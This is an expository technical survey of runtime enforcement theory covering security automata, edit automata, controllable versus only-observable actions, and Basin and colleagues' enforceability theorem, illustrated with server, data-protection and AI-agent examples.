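# Runtime enforcement when some actions can be observed but not controlled

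## Runtime enforcement and the assumption that every action can be blocked

Runtime enforcement is the area of computer science that studies how to keep a system within a set of rules while it runs. A mechanism called an enforcer monitors each step and intervenes before the system breaks a rule. Firewalls do this, and so does the part of an operating system that denies a program access to a file. Around 2000, computer scientists began to work out which rules an enforcer can uphold, and for about a decade their models assumed that it could block any step it detected in advance.

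*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that shows the problem with this assumption. A server has five possible events: a failure, a login, a request, a delivery, and a clock tick marking one unit of time. One rule forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure, such as a failed login attempt. An enforcer can uphold this rule by counting ticks after each failure and refusing logins until enough time has passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. Suppose a request has arrived and the clock has ticked three times without a delivery. The next tick will break the rule unless a delivery comes first. The enforcer can foresee this and can shut down the whole server, but it can't stop the clock from ticking.

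### Traces and policies

An *action* is one step of the system or its surroundings that the enforcer can see (many papers say "event"). A *trace* is the finite or infinite sequence of actions in one run, such as failure, tick, tick, login. A *prefix* is an initial part of a trace, such as failure, tick. A *policy* is a set of permitted traces, and a run complies if its trace is in the set. The example trace above is not in the set for the login rule because the login comes too soon after the failure.

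*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), the paper that began the theory, first defines a security policy more broadly than this, as a condition on the whole set of runs that a system could produce. Some real requirements need the broader definition. For example, whether information leaks from a variable x into a variable y depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs, so one run is not enough to determine it. But an enforcer observes only one run, so the theory of enforcement is limited to policies that classify individual traces as permitted or forbidden.

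Among these, Alpern and Schneider (1985) distinguished two kinds in *Defining Liveness*. A policy $P$ is a *safety property* if every violation has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. Formally, every trace $\sigma \notin P$ has a finite prefix $\sigma_i$ such that $\sigma_i\tau \notin P$ for every continuation $\tau$. Mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from being in the same protected section of code at once, is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo a violation. A policy $P$ is a *liveness property* if every finite trace can be extended to satisfy it, meaning that for every finite trace $\alpha$ there is some continuation $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta \in P$. "Every request is eventually served" is a liveness property because a pending request can still be served, however long it has waited.

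Many policies are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, the policy that a program halts with the right answer combines a safety property (if it halts, the answer is right) with a liveness property (it halts). Alpern and Schneider proved that every policy $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $S$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ be all traces except those that are in $S$ but not in $P$. A trace is then in both $S$ and $L$ exactly when it is in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because, if some finite trace had no continuation in $L$, one could remove all its continuations from $S$ and get a smaller safety property that still contained $P$.

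Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Every request is eventually followed by a delivery" is a liveness property, but "every request is followed by a delivery within three time units" is a safety property, because the violation occurs at the fourth tick and no later delivery can repair it. Both rules on the server are therefore safety properties, so the distinction between safety and liveness does not explain how they differ.

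*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets out the remaining two terms as principles that an enforcer should meet. *Soundness* means that every trace the enforcer lets through complies with the policy. *Transparency* means that the enforcer leaves compliant runs unchanged. An enforcer can easily have one without the other. If it refuses every login, it is sound for the login rule but not transparent, since it also turns away a user who logs in a week after the last failure. An enforcer that never intervenes is transparent, but it isn't sound because it lets any violation of the rule through.

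### Schneider's execution monitor

Schneider studied a kind of enforcer he called an execution monitor, which observes each action of the system just before it happens and can halt the system. It decides based only on the actions so far, and can't read the program in advance to work out what the system will do next or what it might have done instead. Schneider counted firewalls, security kernels and most other enforcement mechanisms in the literature as execution monitors.

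He described the policy for such a monitor with a *security automaton*, a set of states with transitions between them, where each transition admits certain actions. His first example forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read yet" state, where it admits every action. A file read moves it to a "file read" state, where it admits everything except a send. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and, before each action, checks whether the current state has a transition that admits that action. If there is one, the action goes ahead and the automaton follows the transition. Otherwise the monitor halts the program before the action happens. In the example, it does so when a program that has read a file tries to send a message.

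Halting a whole server over one early login would be drastic, so in practice an enforcer often denies the action and lets the system try something else. Schneider also considered letting the monitor notify the system so that the system can substitute another step, which doesn't change which policies the monitor can enforce. Denying an action and halting the system are therefore nearly equivalent in the theory, and "blocking" covers both.

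Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. If the trace so far is forbidden, the monitor has to block it, even if some continuation would satisfy the policy, because the system might stop there and leave a forbidden trace behind. Blocking rules out every continuation, so a policy that the monitor enforces faithfully can't contain a trace with a forbidden prefix. The monitor must also act after finitely many actions, so every forbidden trace needs a finite prefix that is already forbidden. Every forbidden trace therefore has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

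In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. A seller who takes the money and then does nothing still complies with this restriction. The stronger policy, that payment guarantees service, isn't a safety property, so the monitor can't enforce it.

### Safety properties that no monitor can enforce

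Schneider said plainly that the converse does not hold, because some safety properties have no monitor that can enforce them. Halting a system enforces a policy only if it stops further actions from occurring, and for some safety properties it does not. His counterexample is an availability rule from earlier work by Virgil Gligor, under which nobody may be denied the use of a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. The rule is a safety property because it is violated as soon as the time is up. But the actions that the automaton has to read include the passing of time, and, in Schneider's words, "the passage of time cannot be stopped". If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because halting the system also halts the count.

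Both versions of Gligor's rule limit how many actions of a certain kind may occur. One counts execution steps, which the system produces, and the other counts seconds, which pass whether or not the system runs. The definition of a safety property does not capture this difference, because it depends only on which traces the policy permits.

Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement by blocking, but not sufficient. Schneider left it at the remark and the example, without a general test for telling the enforceable safety properties from the rest. (There is a separate gap as well, which Basin and colleagues credit to later authors: the enforcer has to be able to compute whether a trace is permitted, so a safety property that no program can decide is also out of reach.)

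The enforcer can detect a late delivery but can't prevent it. When the fourth tick comes, it recognizes the violation as surely as it recognizes an early login, and it can write a log entry or alert an operator. Such an alarm may be well worth having, but it doesn't enforce the delivery rule, because enforcement requires keeping the violating action from happening. *On the Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties* draws the same contrast, calling monitors for runtime verification "execution observers" and runtime enforcers "execution modifiers". Basin and colleagues note that checking for compliance is simpler than enforcement, since the checker need only find violations and report them.

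Blocking an earlier action does not help either. Once the request has been made, halting the server only ensures that the delivery never comes. In Basin and colleagues' example, the enforcer can refuse the request itself, but a request on its own breaks no rule. An enforcer that refused requests as a precaution would be sound but not transparent, because it would also refuse every request that the server was going to answer in time.

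### Edit automata

Ligatti and colleagues let the enforcer do more than block. Their suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the system continue, their insertion automaton can add actions, and their *edit automaton* can do both. Whether this lets the enforcer handle more policies depends on how strictly transparency is defined. If the enforcer must output each permitted action before it reads the next, and the system might produce any sequence of actions, edit automata still enforce only safety properties. If the output for a compliant run need only be equivalent to that run, an edit automaton can enforce any policy on finite traces that a program can decide. It withholds actions until the trace so far complies, then releases them together. In their example of a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them, the automaton holds back the taking until the payment arrives,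 then outputs both. This assumes that a withheld action hasn't yet happened. To enforce the delivery rule in the same way, an edit automaton would have to hold back the fourth tick until the delivery arrived, or insert a delivery that nobody had made. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of enforcer fails when it can't effectively suppress or insert an action that matters to the policy. But their model doesn't distinguish such actions from others, and Basin and colleagues say that edit automata and the other models they review all "assume that all system actions are controllable".

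### Two kinds of action

Some recent models still assume that a monitor can block every action. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) concerns AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses what to do next, and defines a monitor that can "allow or block each proposed event". This assumption is reasonable for steps that the agent itself proposes, but much less so for a passing deadline or a message from outside, since nobody submits these to the monitor for approval. Other recent work limits what can be blocked from the start. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), on when people are justified in relying on AI systems, a safeguard can suppress only the events that the system controls. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), on agents that use tools, traces the distinction between events that can be controlled and those that can only be observed to Basin and his co-authors,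 as a relaxation of one of the classical assumptions.

Basin and colleagues make a small change to Schneider's model by dividing actions into *controllable actions*, which the enforcer can prevent, and *only-observable actions*, which it can see but not prevent. (If an enforcer can also delay or cause some actions, the second term is best kept for those it can't prevent, delay or cause.) Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, has long used a similar division. On the server, logins, requests and deliveries are controllable, while ticks and failures are only observable. The login rule is violated at a login, which the enforcer can prevent, but the delivery rule is violated at a tick, which it can't. Basin and colleagues' criterion depends on this difference. The division also lets us state Schneider's question more precisely: given a policy and which actions the enforcer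 can block or only observe, is there an enforcer that prevents every violation and leaves every compliant run alone?

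## Sorting actions by what the enforcer can do to them

To answer that question for a real system, someone has to list its actions and work out whether the enforcer can prevent each one, drop it while the system carries on, delay it, or cause it.

An enforcer can have some of these powers over an action and lack others, so saying that it "controls" the action is too vague. An enforcer that can shut down a server can prevent every login, but it can drop a single login only if the server can continue after a refusal. Basin and colleagues describe one way to support this, in which the server requests permission from the enforcer before each controllable action and only notifies it of the others.

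An enforcer can drop an email by refusing to send it, but it can't delay one while the program runs on as if the message had been sent. Edit automata withhold actions in this second way. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes a passage in which Ligatti and his co-authors concede that this can't work for email. The program may wait for a reply, which won't come until the message has been sent, and the enforcer can't undo the sending. Ligatti's group therefore call sending email "unsuppressible", while Khoury and Hallé list it among the actions that an enforcer can suppress. The two papers don't really disagree, because Ligatti's group mean withholding the message unnoticed and Khoury and Hallé mean refusing to send it.

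An enforcer may also be able to delay an action that it can't cause. Ligatti's group mention actions that an enforcer can't insert because they require a secret key it doesn't have. Without the key, the enforcer can't sign a payment order itself, but it may well be able to hold one that the program has already signed and release it an hour later.

### Why actions escape control

Time and physical failure, the two cases on the server, are the clearest examples of actions that an enforcer can observe but not control. Basin and colleagues treat failures as only observable because an enforcer that controlled them could prevent them.

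Other actions could be prevented, but not by the enforcer. For example, administrators assign roles and permissions to users, and most subsystems can observe these changes but not prevent them. A subsystem can still act on what it observes, such as by refusing a request from a user who has just lost a role.

Renard, Falcone and colleagues, in *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, give an example from aircraft. When a pilot activates the spoilers, which reduce lift, the command travels from a panel to the flight control system and then to the spoilers. An enforcer at the spoilers can block events there that would lead to an incoherent state, but it can only observe the pilot's command. A mechanism at the panel might be able to intercept the command, so whether an action is controllable depends on the enforcer's location as well as on the action.

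An action can also be uncontrollable because the program depends on it. Suppose a program reads a value and then displays it. If the enforcer delays the read, the program can't display the value. Renard and colleagues therefore count such a read as uncontrollable, along with urgent messages, which an enforcer may not delay. Khoury and Hallé mention internal computations that the enforcer can't suppress, and actions whose removal would break the program.

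Some of these limits are permanent, such as an enforcer's inability to control the passage of time. An engineer may be able to overcome others by giving the enforcer a missing key, moving it to a place where it can intercept more actions, or changing the program so that it needs the enforcer's approval before acting.

### The classifications side by side

Basin and colleagues' two classes depend on a single question, whether the enforcer can prevent the action. Khoury and Hallé also ask whether it can insert the action into a run, which gives four classes:

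- *Controllable* actions are those that the enforcer can both insert and suppress, such as opening a file.
- *Insertable* actions are those that it can add but not suppress. Their example is an extra delay before the system processes a request, since an enforcer can add waiting time to a run but can't take any away.
- *Suppressible* actions are those that it can prevent but not insert, such as decrypting a file or receiving input from a user.
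- *Observable* actions are those that it can neither insert nor suppress.

The four classes form a lattice, a partial order in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Controllable is at the top and observable at the bottom. Insertable and suppressible lie between them, and neither ranks above the other.

In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues sort actions into causable, suppressible and only observable. Hublet, Basin and Krstić illustrate the same three classes with doors in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. Their enforcer can close a door, so closing is causable, and it can keep a door closed, so opening is suppressible. It can't hold a door open, so closing isn't suppressible. A sensor reports knocks, but the enforcer can neither cause nor prevent them, so knocking is only observable.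 The enforcer therefore can't enforce a ban on knocking, even though the ban is a safety property. Hublet, Basin and Krstić acknowledge that some actions might in general be both suppressible and causable, but assume that none are.

| What the enforcer can do | Basin and colleagues | Khoury and Hallé | Hublet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the action and cause it | controllable | controllable | no class |
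| Prevent it but not cause it | controllable | suppressible | suppressible |
| Cause it but not prevent it | only observable | insertable | causable |
| Neither | only observable | observable | only observable |

The table has no row for delay because Khoury and Hallé treat it as a suppression followed by an insertion. In their model, an enforcer can therefore delay only the actions in the top class. The signed payment order doesn't fit this scheme well. The enforcer can hold it and release it later, so it is more than suppressible, but the enforcer can't create one, so it isn't fully controllable. Renard and colleagues instead classify actions by whether the enforcer can delay them. The enforcer can store a "controllable" action in memory and release it later, or keep it forever, but can't drop it. It must let every uncontrollable action through immediately.

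The meaning of "controllable" therefore depends on the paper. An action that Basin and colleagues call controllable may be one that the enforcer can stop but never produce, whereas Renard and colleagues use the word for an action that the enforcer can postpone.

In the lattice, the older models differ only in where they place actions. In Schneider's model, every action is suppressible. Ligatti and his co-authors put every action in the top class. Basin and colleagues classify every action as either suppressible or observable.

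### What each kind of control makes possible

Khoury and Hallé's main theorem states which policies an enforcer can uphold for any placement of the actions in the lattice. It assumes that the system might perform any action next, or stop, at any moment. (A second version covers cases where analysis of the program has ruled out some traces.) It also uses the strict form of transparency, which requires the enforcer to leave compliant runs unchanged. Under these assumptions, an enforcer can act in three ways.

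The enforcer can hold actions back while the trace doesn't comply and release them once it does, as the edit automaton does in the apple market. It must be able to both suppress and insert every action it holds, because it takes the action out of the trace and later puts it back. This method fails if even one clock tick occurs between the taking of the apples and the payment. The enforcer can't hold the tick, and letting it through before the taking changes the order of the trace.

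It can block an action after which no continuation would comply. For this it only needs to be able to suppress that action.

The third way is available only when exactly one permitted continuation remains. The enforcer can then stop the system and perform that continuation itself. To do so, it must be able to suppress the action at which it steps in and insert all the actions that follow. Ligatti and his co-authors call this the "corner case".

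According to the theorem, a policy is enforceable exactly when these methods deal with every possible trace. The enforcer may combine them, for instance by holding some actions back, releasing them, and blocking a later one.

To show that this is sufficient, Khoury and Hallé construct an edit automaton that stores the sequence of actions it has released and the sequence it is holding. When a new action arrives, the automaton checks whether the whole trace now complies. If it does, the automaton releases everything. If it doesn't and several permitted continuations remain, the automaton holds the new action too. If only one remains, it outputs that continuation. They treat blocking as the special case in which the only remaining continuation is empty.

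For the other direction, suppose a permitted trace has a forbidden prefix that ends in an action outside the top class, and the corner case doesn't apply. Like Schneider's monitor, the enforcer can't let that action through, because the system might stop there. It can't withhold the action either, because the run might still comply, and the enforcer couldn't then put the action back.

Their formula for the theorem is slightly too broad. Read literally, it classifies the ban on knocking as enforceable, because every prefix of a run without knocks is also free of knocks. Their separate condition for safety properties is a better guide because it excludes this case by requiring that the enforcer be able to suppress the violating action.

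Two earlier results follow as special cases. If every action is suppressible, the enforceable policies are the safety properties, as in Schneider's model. If every action is in the top class, the enforceable policies are the *infinite renewal* properties and the corner case, as Ligatti et al. showed. An infinite renewal property permits an infinite trace exactly when it permits infinitely many of the trace's prefixes. During a permitted infinite run, an enforcer that holds actions back will therefore always reach another point at which it can release them.

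The theorem also narrows some earlier claims. Ligatti and his co-authors gave bounded availability, which requires a program that acquires a protected resource to release it, as an example of an enforceable policy. Khoury and Hallé point out that it is enforceable only if every action between the acquisition and the release is in the top class. The trace doesn't comply until the release, so the enforcer has to hold back everything that happens in the meantime, and a single incoming message that it can't hold makes the policy unenforceable.

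Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file is less affected by uncontrollable actions. It remains enforceable as long as the enforcer can suppress every send, since only a send can violate it. This requirement is easy to meet if the program can send only through the monitor, but it is not met if the program has another channel that the monitor can observe but not block.

### More control never hurts

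The first of Khoury and Hallé's two corollaries is that moving an action up the lattice never shrinks the set of enforceable policies. If an engineer gives the enforcer a missing key, so that a suppressible action becomes controllable, every policy that was enforceable before is still enforceable. They conclude that any effort to give the enforcer more control "is rewarded by" a larger set of enforceable policies. But the corollary only guarantees that the set doesn't get smaller, and the policy the engineer cares about may remain unenforceable. On the server, for example, power over failures would not make the delivery rule enforceable.

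The second corollary is that if the enforcer can observe every action but control none, the only policy it can enforce is the one that permits every trace, $P = \Sigma^\infty$, where $\Sigma$ is the set of actions and $\Sigma^\infty$ is the set of all finite and infinite traces over it.

The power to insert actions doesn't change this on its own if transparency is strict, because all three ways to act begin with the enforcer holding back or blocking an action. Insertion becomes much more useful if the enforcer may add actions to compliant runs as well. The enforcer can then close any file that a program has left open before the program ends. Even if it can't block the action *a*, it can uphold a rule that *a* never occurs twice in a row by inserting some other action after each *a*. However, it also does this in runs where no second *a* was coming.

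A loose definition of transparency can also make the theory trivial. If the enforcer may drop any actions and still count as transparent, it can drop them all and so enforce every policy that permits the empty trace. Khoury and Hallé acknowledge that this isn't particularly useful and see it as a reason to look for a stricter definition, under which an enforcer would remove only the actions that violate the policy.

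### A worked classification

Hublet and colleagues apply their three classes to a system that handles personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The system logs five kinds of action. They assume it is built so that an enforcer can prevent the use of data and cause its deletion, but can only observe the other three.

| Action | What happens | Prevent? | Cause? | Label |
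|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | the system uses an item of a user's data | yes | no | suppressible |
| Delete | the system deletes an item | no | yes | causable |
| Consent | a user agrees to the use of a category of data | no | no | only observable |
| Legal ground | the organisation in charge claims a legal ground for processing an item | no | no | only observable |
| Deletion request | a user asks for the deletion of an item | no | no | only observable |

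The system carries out uses and deletions, and the other three actions are decisions people make. An enforcer could perhaps prevent deletion requests by taking the request form offline, but that would defeat the rule's purpose of giving users a right to deletion.

Two policies depend on different labels. The first, lawfulness, requires that whenever the system uses an item, the user has consented to the use of that category of data or the organisation has claimed a legal ground for that item. Every violation happens at a use, so the enforcer can uphold the policy by suppressing any use that has neither basis. It needs to observe consents and legal grounds but doesn't need to control them.

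The second policy is that the system must delete an item within 30 days of a request. As with the delivery rule, the violation happens because time passes, so the enforcer can't prevent it by suppressing actions. But this enforcer can cause a deletion, while the server's enforcer could not cause a delivery. It must be able to act before the deadline even if the system reports nothing that day.

Hublet and colleagues give the beginnings of two traces. In one, a user consents on day 10 to the use of her data in categories 1 and 2, and on day 50 the system uses one item from each category. This violates neither policy, so the enforcer need not intervene.

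In the other trace, the user asks on day 10 for the deletion of an item in category 2. The system reports nothing further until day 50, when it reports the use of a different item, from category 1. The enforcer must cause the missing deletion by day 40. On day 50 it must suppress the use, because the trace contains neither a consent for category 1 nor a legal ground for the item.

The labels fit these two policies, but a third policy might need others. If the organisation had to keep certain records for some years, the enforcer would need to suppress their deletion. Deletion would then be both causable and suppressible, and the three-class scheme has no label for that combination. In Khoury and Hallé's lattice, deletion would move up to the top class.

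### How a wrong label changes the verdict

The same set of permitted traces can be enforceable or unenforceable, depending on which actions the enforcer can control. Basin and colleagues give an example in which every ordinary action has a matching "undo" action. The policy requires that after a failure the system undo everything it has done, in reverse order, before it continues. In one run, the system performs two steps, fails, undoes the second step, and fails again before undoing the first. The second failure breaks the policy. If failures are controllable, the enforcer can stop the system just before the second one, so the policy is enforceable. Failures are normally only observable, which makes the policy unenforceable.

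In the data-protection example, the label on use depends on when the system reports it. In the model of Hublet and colleagues, the system reports suppressible actions before it performs them and the others afterwards. If a team labels use as suppressible, but the program writes its log entry only after it has read the data, the order to suppress the use comes too late. Use is then only observable, and the lawfulness policy isn't enforceable. The team can only confirm which label is right by checking the code. The deletion policy fails in a similar way if an outside contractor holds some of the data and deletes it on their own schedule, because the enforcer then can't cause the deletion.

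A wrong label can also make a policy enforceable but useless. Suppose someone marks consent as causable because the enforcer has write access to the consent records. The enforcer can then satisfy the lawfulness policy by recording consent whenever the system is about to use some data, even if no user has agreed. Consent should be marked as causable only if the enforcer can make the user agree.

Khoury and Hallé's first corollary implies that labeling an action too low in the lattice may make an enforceable policy look unenforceable, but any policy that passes is also enforceable in the real system. Labeling an action too high may let through a policy that the enforcer then fails to uphold. "Only observable" is therefore the safe label to start from when the right label is in doubt. It can't be used for every action, though, because by the second corollary no policy that forbids anything would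 then be enforceable.

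## Testing whether a policy can be enforced by blocking alone

Once an engineer has sorted the actions into those the enforcer can block and those it can only observe, an exact test determines whether blocking alone can enforce a given policy. Basin and colleagues presented the test at a conference in 2012 and published a journal version in 2013. Their enforcer works like Schneider's monitor, except that it allows every only-observable action, even when it detects a violation.

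The test has three inputs: the policy $P$, the set $O$ of only-observable actions, and a *trace universe* $U$, the set of traces the engineer assumes are possible. $U$ can't be empty, and it has to contain every prefix of each of its traces, because a system that produces a trace also produces all its prefixes. On the server, $U$ consists of the infinite traces in which the clock ticks infinitely often, together with their finite prefixes. This universe includes every finite sequence of actions and excludes only infinite runs in which the clock eventually stops ticking, such as a run that ends in endless logins.

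### The definition

Basin and colleagues model the enforcer's decisions with a Turing machine $M$, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. $M$ takes as input the trace so far followed by the action the enforcer has just intercepted, and accepts or rejects this extended trace. Let $A$ be the set of finite traces that $M$ accepts.

The enforcer stops the system when $M$ rejects a trace, so accepting an extension of that trace would have no effect. A finite trace therefore gets past the enforcer only if $M$ accepts all its prefixes, including the trace itself. The set of these traces is $\mathrm{trunc}(A)$. An infinite run gets past if all its finite prefixes do, and adding these runs to $\mathrm{trunc}(A)$ gives $\mathrm{cl}(\mathrm{trunc}(A))$.

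The policy $P$ is enforceable in $U$ with the only-observable actions $O$ if some $M$ meets four conditions. (The dot below means "followed by", and $\Sigma$ is the set of all actions.)

1. $M$ halts on every trace in $(\mathrm{trunc}(A)\cdot\Sigma)\cap U$.
2. $M$ accepts every trace in $(\mathrm{trunc}(A)\cdot O)\cap U$.
3. $\mathrm{cl}(\mathrm{trunc}(A))\cap U = P\cap U$.
4. $M$ accepts the empty trace.

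Condition 1 guarantees that $M$ returns an answer for every input the enforcer gives it. $M$ may run forever on other inputs, since the enforcer never gives it those.

Condition 2, which is new, requires $M$ to accept an only-observable action whenever the trace so far has got past the enforcer, because the enforcer cannot block that action. Condition 3 requires everything that gets past the enforcer to comply with the policy. Together, the two conditions mean that an only-observable action must never be the step that breaks the policy.

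Condition 3 combines soundness, which means that every possible trace that gets past the enforcer complies (left to right), with transparency, which means that every possible trace that complies gets past (right to left). Condition 4 means that the system can start.

The definition covers only the decision to accept or reject an action. Basin and colleagues deliberately leave out how the enforcer intercepts actions and what the system does after a rejection.

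### The login rule passes

In the formal version of the login rule, a login is a violation if three or fewer ticks separate it from an earlier failure. The enforcer therefore has to wait for the fourth tick. A failure may happen just before a tick, in which case the third tick comes little more than two time units later. Only the fourth tick shows that three full units have passed. (The formula that Basin and colleagues print for both server rules contains a slip, since it literally permits every infinite trace. Their discussion makes clear that an infinite trace is a violation if one of its finite prefixes is.)

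A small program is enough to enforce this rule. It keeps a counter that starts at 4. A failure sets the counter to 0, each tick raises it by one up to a maximum of 4, and the program accepts a login only when the counter is at 4. The ticks can come from the system or from a clock inside the enforcer. Here is one run, on a server that carries on after a refusal:

| Intercepted action | Counter before | Decision | Counter after |
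|---|---|---|---|
| failure | 4 | accept | 0 |
| tick | 0 | accept | 1 |
| tick | 1 | accept | 2 |
| login | 2 | refuse | 2 |
| tick | 2 | accept | 3 |
| tick | 3 | accept | 4 |
| login | 4 | accept | 4 |

The program always returns an answer, and it accepts the empty trace. It accepts every failure and every tick, as condition 2 requires, which is safe because neither can break the rule. It rejects a login exactly when the login would break the rule, so condition 3 holds too.

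### The delivery rule fails

The delivery rule is violated when more than three ticks follow a request with no delivery in between. Suppose some $M$ met all four conditions for this rule. A request alone complies, so $M$ must accept it by condition 3. The same is true of a request followed by one, two or three ticks. A fourth tick can be observed but not controlled, so $M$ must accept it by condition 2. But $M$ has then accepted a trace that violates the rule, which contradicts condition 3, so no such $M$ exists.

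Stopping the server right after the third tick is not a valid way to enforce the rule. The resulting trace would comply, because in Basin and colleagues' version of the rule, a server that stops before the deadline has not violated it. But as Basin's tutorial slides, *Enforceable Security Policies*, explain, stopping the server before the fourth tick would break transparency, because the trace complies at that point. The delivery might have arrived a moment later.

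### A narrower notion of safety

Since both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, Basin and colleagues define a narrower notion that takes account of $U$ and $O$. A policy is *$(U,O)$-safety* if every possible trace that violates it has a finite prefix that does not end in an only-observable action and that no possible continuation can repair. In symbols, with $\sigma_i$ for the prefix of $\sigma$ of length $i$ and $\Sigma^*$ for the set of all finite traces:

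$$\forall \sigma\in U:\ \sigma\notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i:\ \sigma_i\notin \Sigma^*\cdot O \ \text{ and }\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_i\tau\notin P\cap U$$

If $U$ contains every trace and $O$ is empty, this is the ordinary definition of a safety property, and it describes Schneider's setting.

A trace that violates the login rule has such a prefix, the one that ends with the early login. For the delivery rule, a request followed by four ticks has only two prefixes that don't end in a tick: the empty trace and the request alone. Both can still be extended to compliant runs, so the rule isn't $(U,O)$-safety.

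The condition has to cover every violating trace, including those that end at the violation. Suppose a user logs in after the fourth tick. The trace that includes the login has a prefix beyond repair that ends in a controllable action, the login itself, but blocking it would come too late. The shorter trace that ends at the fourth tick still fails the condition.

Basin and colleagues also prove that the definition is equivalent to a statement about extending traces:

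$$\mathrm{cl}(\mathrm{pre}_*(P\cap U)\cdot O^*)\cap U\subseteq P$$

Here $\mathrm{pre}_*(P\cap U)$ is the set of finite prefixes of possible, compliant traces, and $O^*$ is the set of finite sequences of only-observable actions. Any possible trace formed by cutting off a compliant run at any point and appending any number of only-observable actions must also comply. The closure $\mathrm{cl}$ extends this requirement to infinite traces.

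This form is easier to use by hand. An engineer checks that a compliant run complies at every step, that no only-observable action can turn a compliant trace into a violation, and that every infinite violation shows up after finitely many steps. If the policy is already known to be a safety property, only the second check is needed. The engineer can take each action in $O$ and look for a situation where it would break the policy. On the server, no such action can break the login rule, but the fourth tick breaks the delivery rule.

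Basin's slides describe a less obvious case from access control, a rule that no user may have two mutually exclusive roles active in the same session, such as submitting payments and approving them. Users activate roles, and administrators decide which roles exclude each other. If a user tries to break the rule by activating a second role, the enforcer can refuse the activation. But an administrator can also break the rule by declaring two roles exclusive while someone has both active. If the enforcer can only observe what administrators do, the rule fails the test. The slides therefore suggest a slightly weaker rule that forbids only activating a role that excludes one already active. Only an activation can violate this rule, so the enforcer uses administrators' changes just to track which roles exclude each other.

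### The theorem

Basin and colleagues' main theorem holds for any universe in which a program can decide whether a finite trace is possible. In such a universe, a policy $P$ is enforceable exactly when:

1. $P$ is $(U,O)$-safety,
2. a program can decide whether a finite trace belongs to $\mathrm{pre}_*(P\cap U)$, and
3. the empty trace complies with $P$.

To see that an enforceable policy has these properties, suppose $M$ meets the definition and a possible trace violates $P$. The enforcer doesn't let this trace through, so $M$ rejects one of its finite prefixes. The shortest such prefix must end in a controllable action, because $M$ accepted everything before that action and would have had to accept it too if it were only observable. No possible continuation of the prefix complies with $P$, because the enforcer doesn't let through anything that continues a rejected prefix. The trace therefore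 has a prefix of the kind $(U,O)$-safety requires.

$M$ may run forever on some inputs, so the proof of decidability builds a second program around it. This program first checks that the trace is possible, then runs $M$ on each prefix, from shortest to longest, and stops at the first rejection. $M$ is certain to halt on each prefix it is given because it has already accepted all the shorter ones. The third property follows directly from conditions 3 and 4 of the definition.

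Conversely, suppose $P$ has all three properties. Let $M$ be the program that decides whether a finite trace is a prefix of some possible, compliant trace. $M$ always halts and accepts the empty trace. By the closure form, adding an only-observable action to an accepted trace gives another accepted trace, and the traces that get past the enforcer are exactly the compliant ones, so all four conditions hold.

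The proof therefore also describes the enforcer, which allows an action if the resulting trace can still be part of a compliant run and blocks it otherwise. The theorem guarantees only that this decision takes finite time, so implementing the enforcer efficiently is a separate problem.

### What each condition excludes

The first condition excludes policies that aren't safety properties, such as "every request is eventually followed by a delivery". It also excludes safety properties that can be violated by an action the enforcer can observe but not control, such as the delivery rule or a ban on failures. The theorem therefore strengthens Schneider's necessary condition and adds what was missing to make it sufficient.

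The second condition excludes policies that no program can check. Suppose a system runs code that users submit, and the policy forbids starting any program that would never finish. This is a safety property because the violation happens when the system starts such a program. The enforcer can block any start, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes, so the enforcer would sometimes wait forever for an answer.

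In practice, a more common problem may be that a program gives an answer but the answer is sometimes wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* describes an AI assistant that sends email and makes payments. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient is easy to check by adding up amounts. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to check, because only a fallible classifier can judge whether a text contains personal information. The paper's theorem about exact enforcement therefore assumes that the enforcer receives correct answers to such questions. Under this assumption, and with an enforcer that can block every proposed action, the theorem's conditions are nearly the same as those of Basin and colleagues. The policy has to be a nonempty safety property, and a program has to be able to decide which finite traces are still good.

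The word "nonempty" corresponds to Basin and colleagues' third condition. Among policies that meet the first condition, the third excludes only those that forbid every possible trace. If at least one possible trace complies, the empty trace is a prefix of it, so $(U,O)$-safety implies that the empty trace also complies.

An engineer with many rules can test them separately. If two policies are enforceable in the same universe with the same labels, so is the policy that requires both, because anything that violates the combined policy violates one of the two, and the enforcer can block that violation. Schneider made the same point about his monitors, which together enforce the conjunction of their policies. The reverse doesn't hold, since the delivery rule isn't enforceable alone but is enforceable when combined with a ban on all requests.

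### How assumptions about the world change the verdict

A policy can fail the test in one trace universe and pass it in another. For example, suppose a rule forbids both login attempts and further failures for three time units after a failure. This rule is unenforceable in the server's usual universe because the enforcer can't prevent a second failure right after the first.

Now suppose that the only failures on this server are failed login attempts, so the universe contains no trace in which a failure occurs without an attempt immediately before it. To break the rule with a second failure, a user would first have to attempt a login too early, and the enforcer refuses that attempt. The rule is now enforceable because the enforcer can block the one action that leads to failures, even though the policy and the labels are the same as before and failures are still only observable.

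If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee fails. A disk error that the server also logs as a failure could occur at any time, and the enforcer would have to let it pass.

Such assumptions can come from static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, as in the second version of Khoury and Hallé's theorem.

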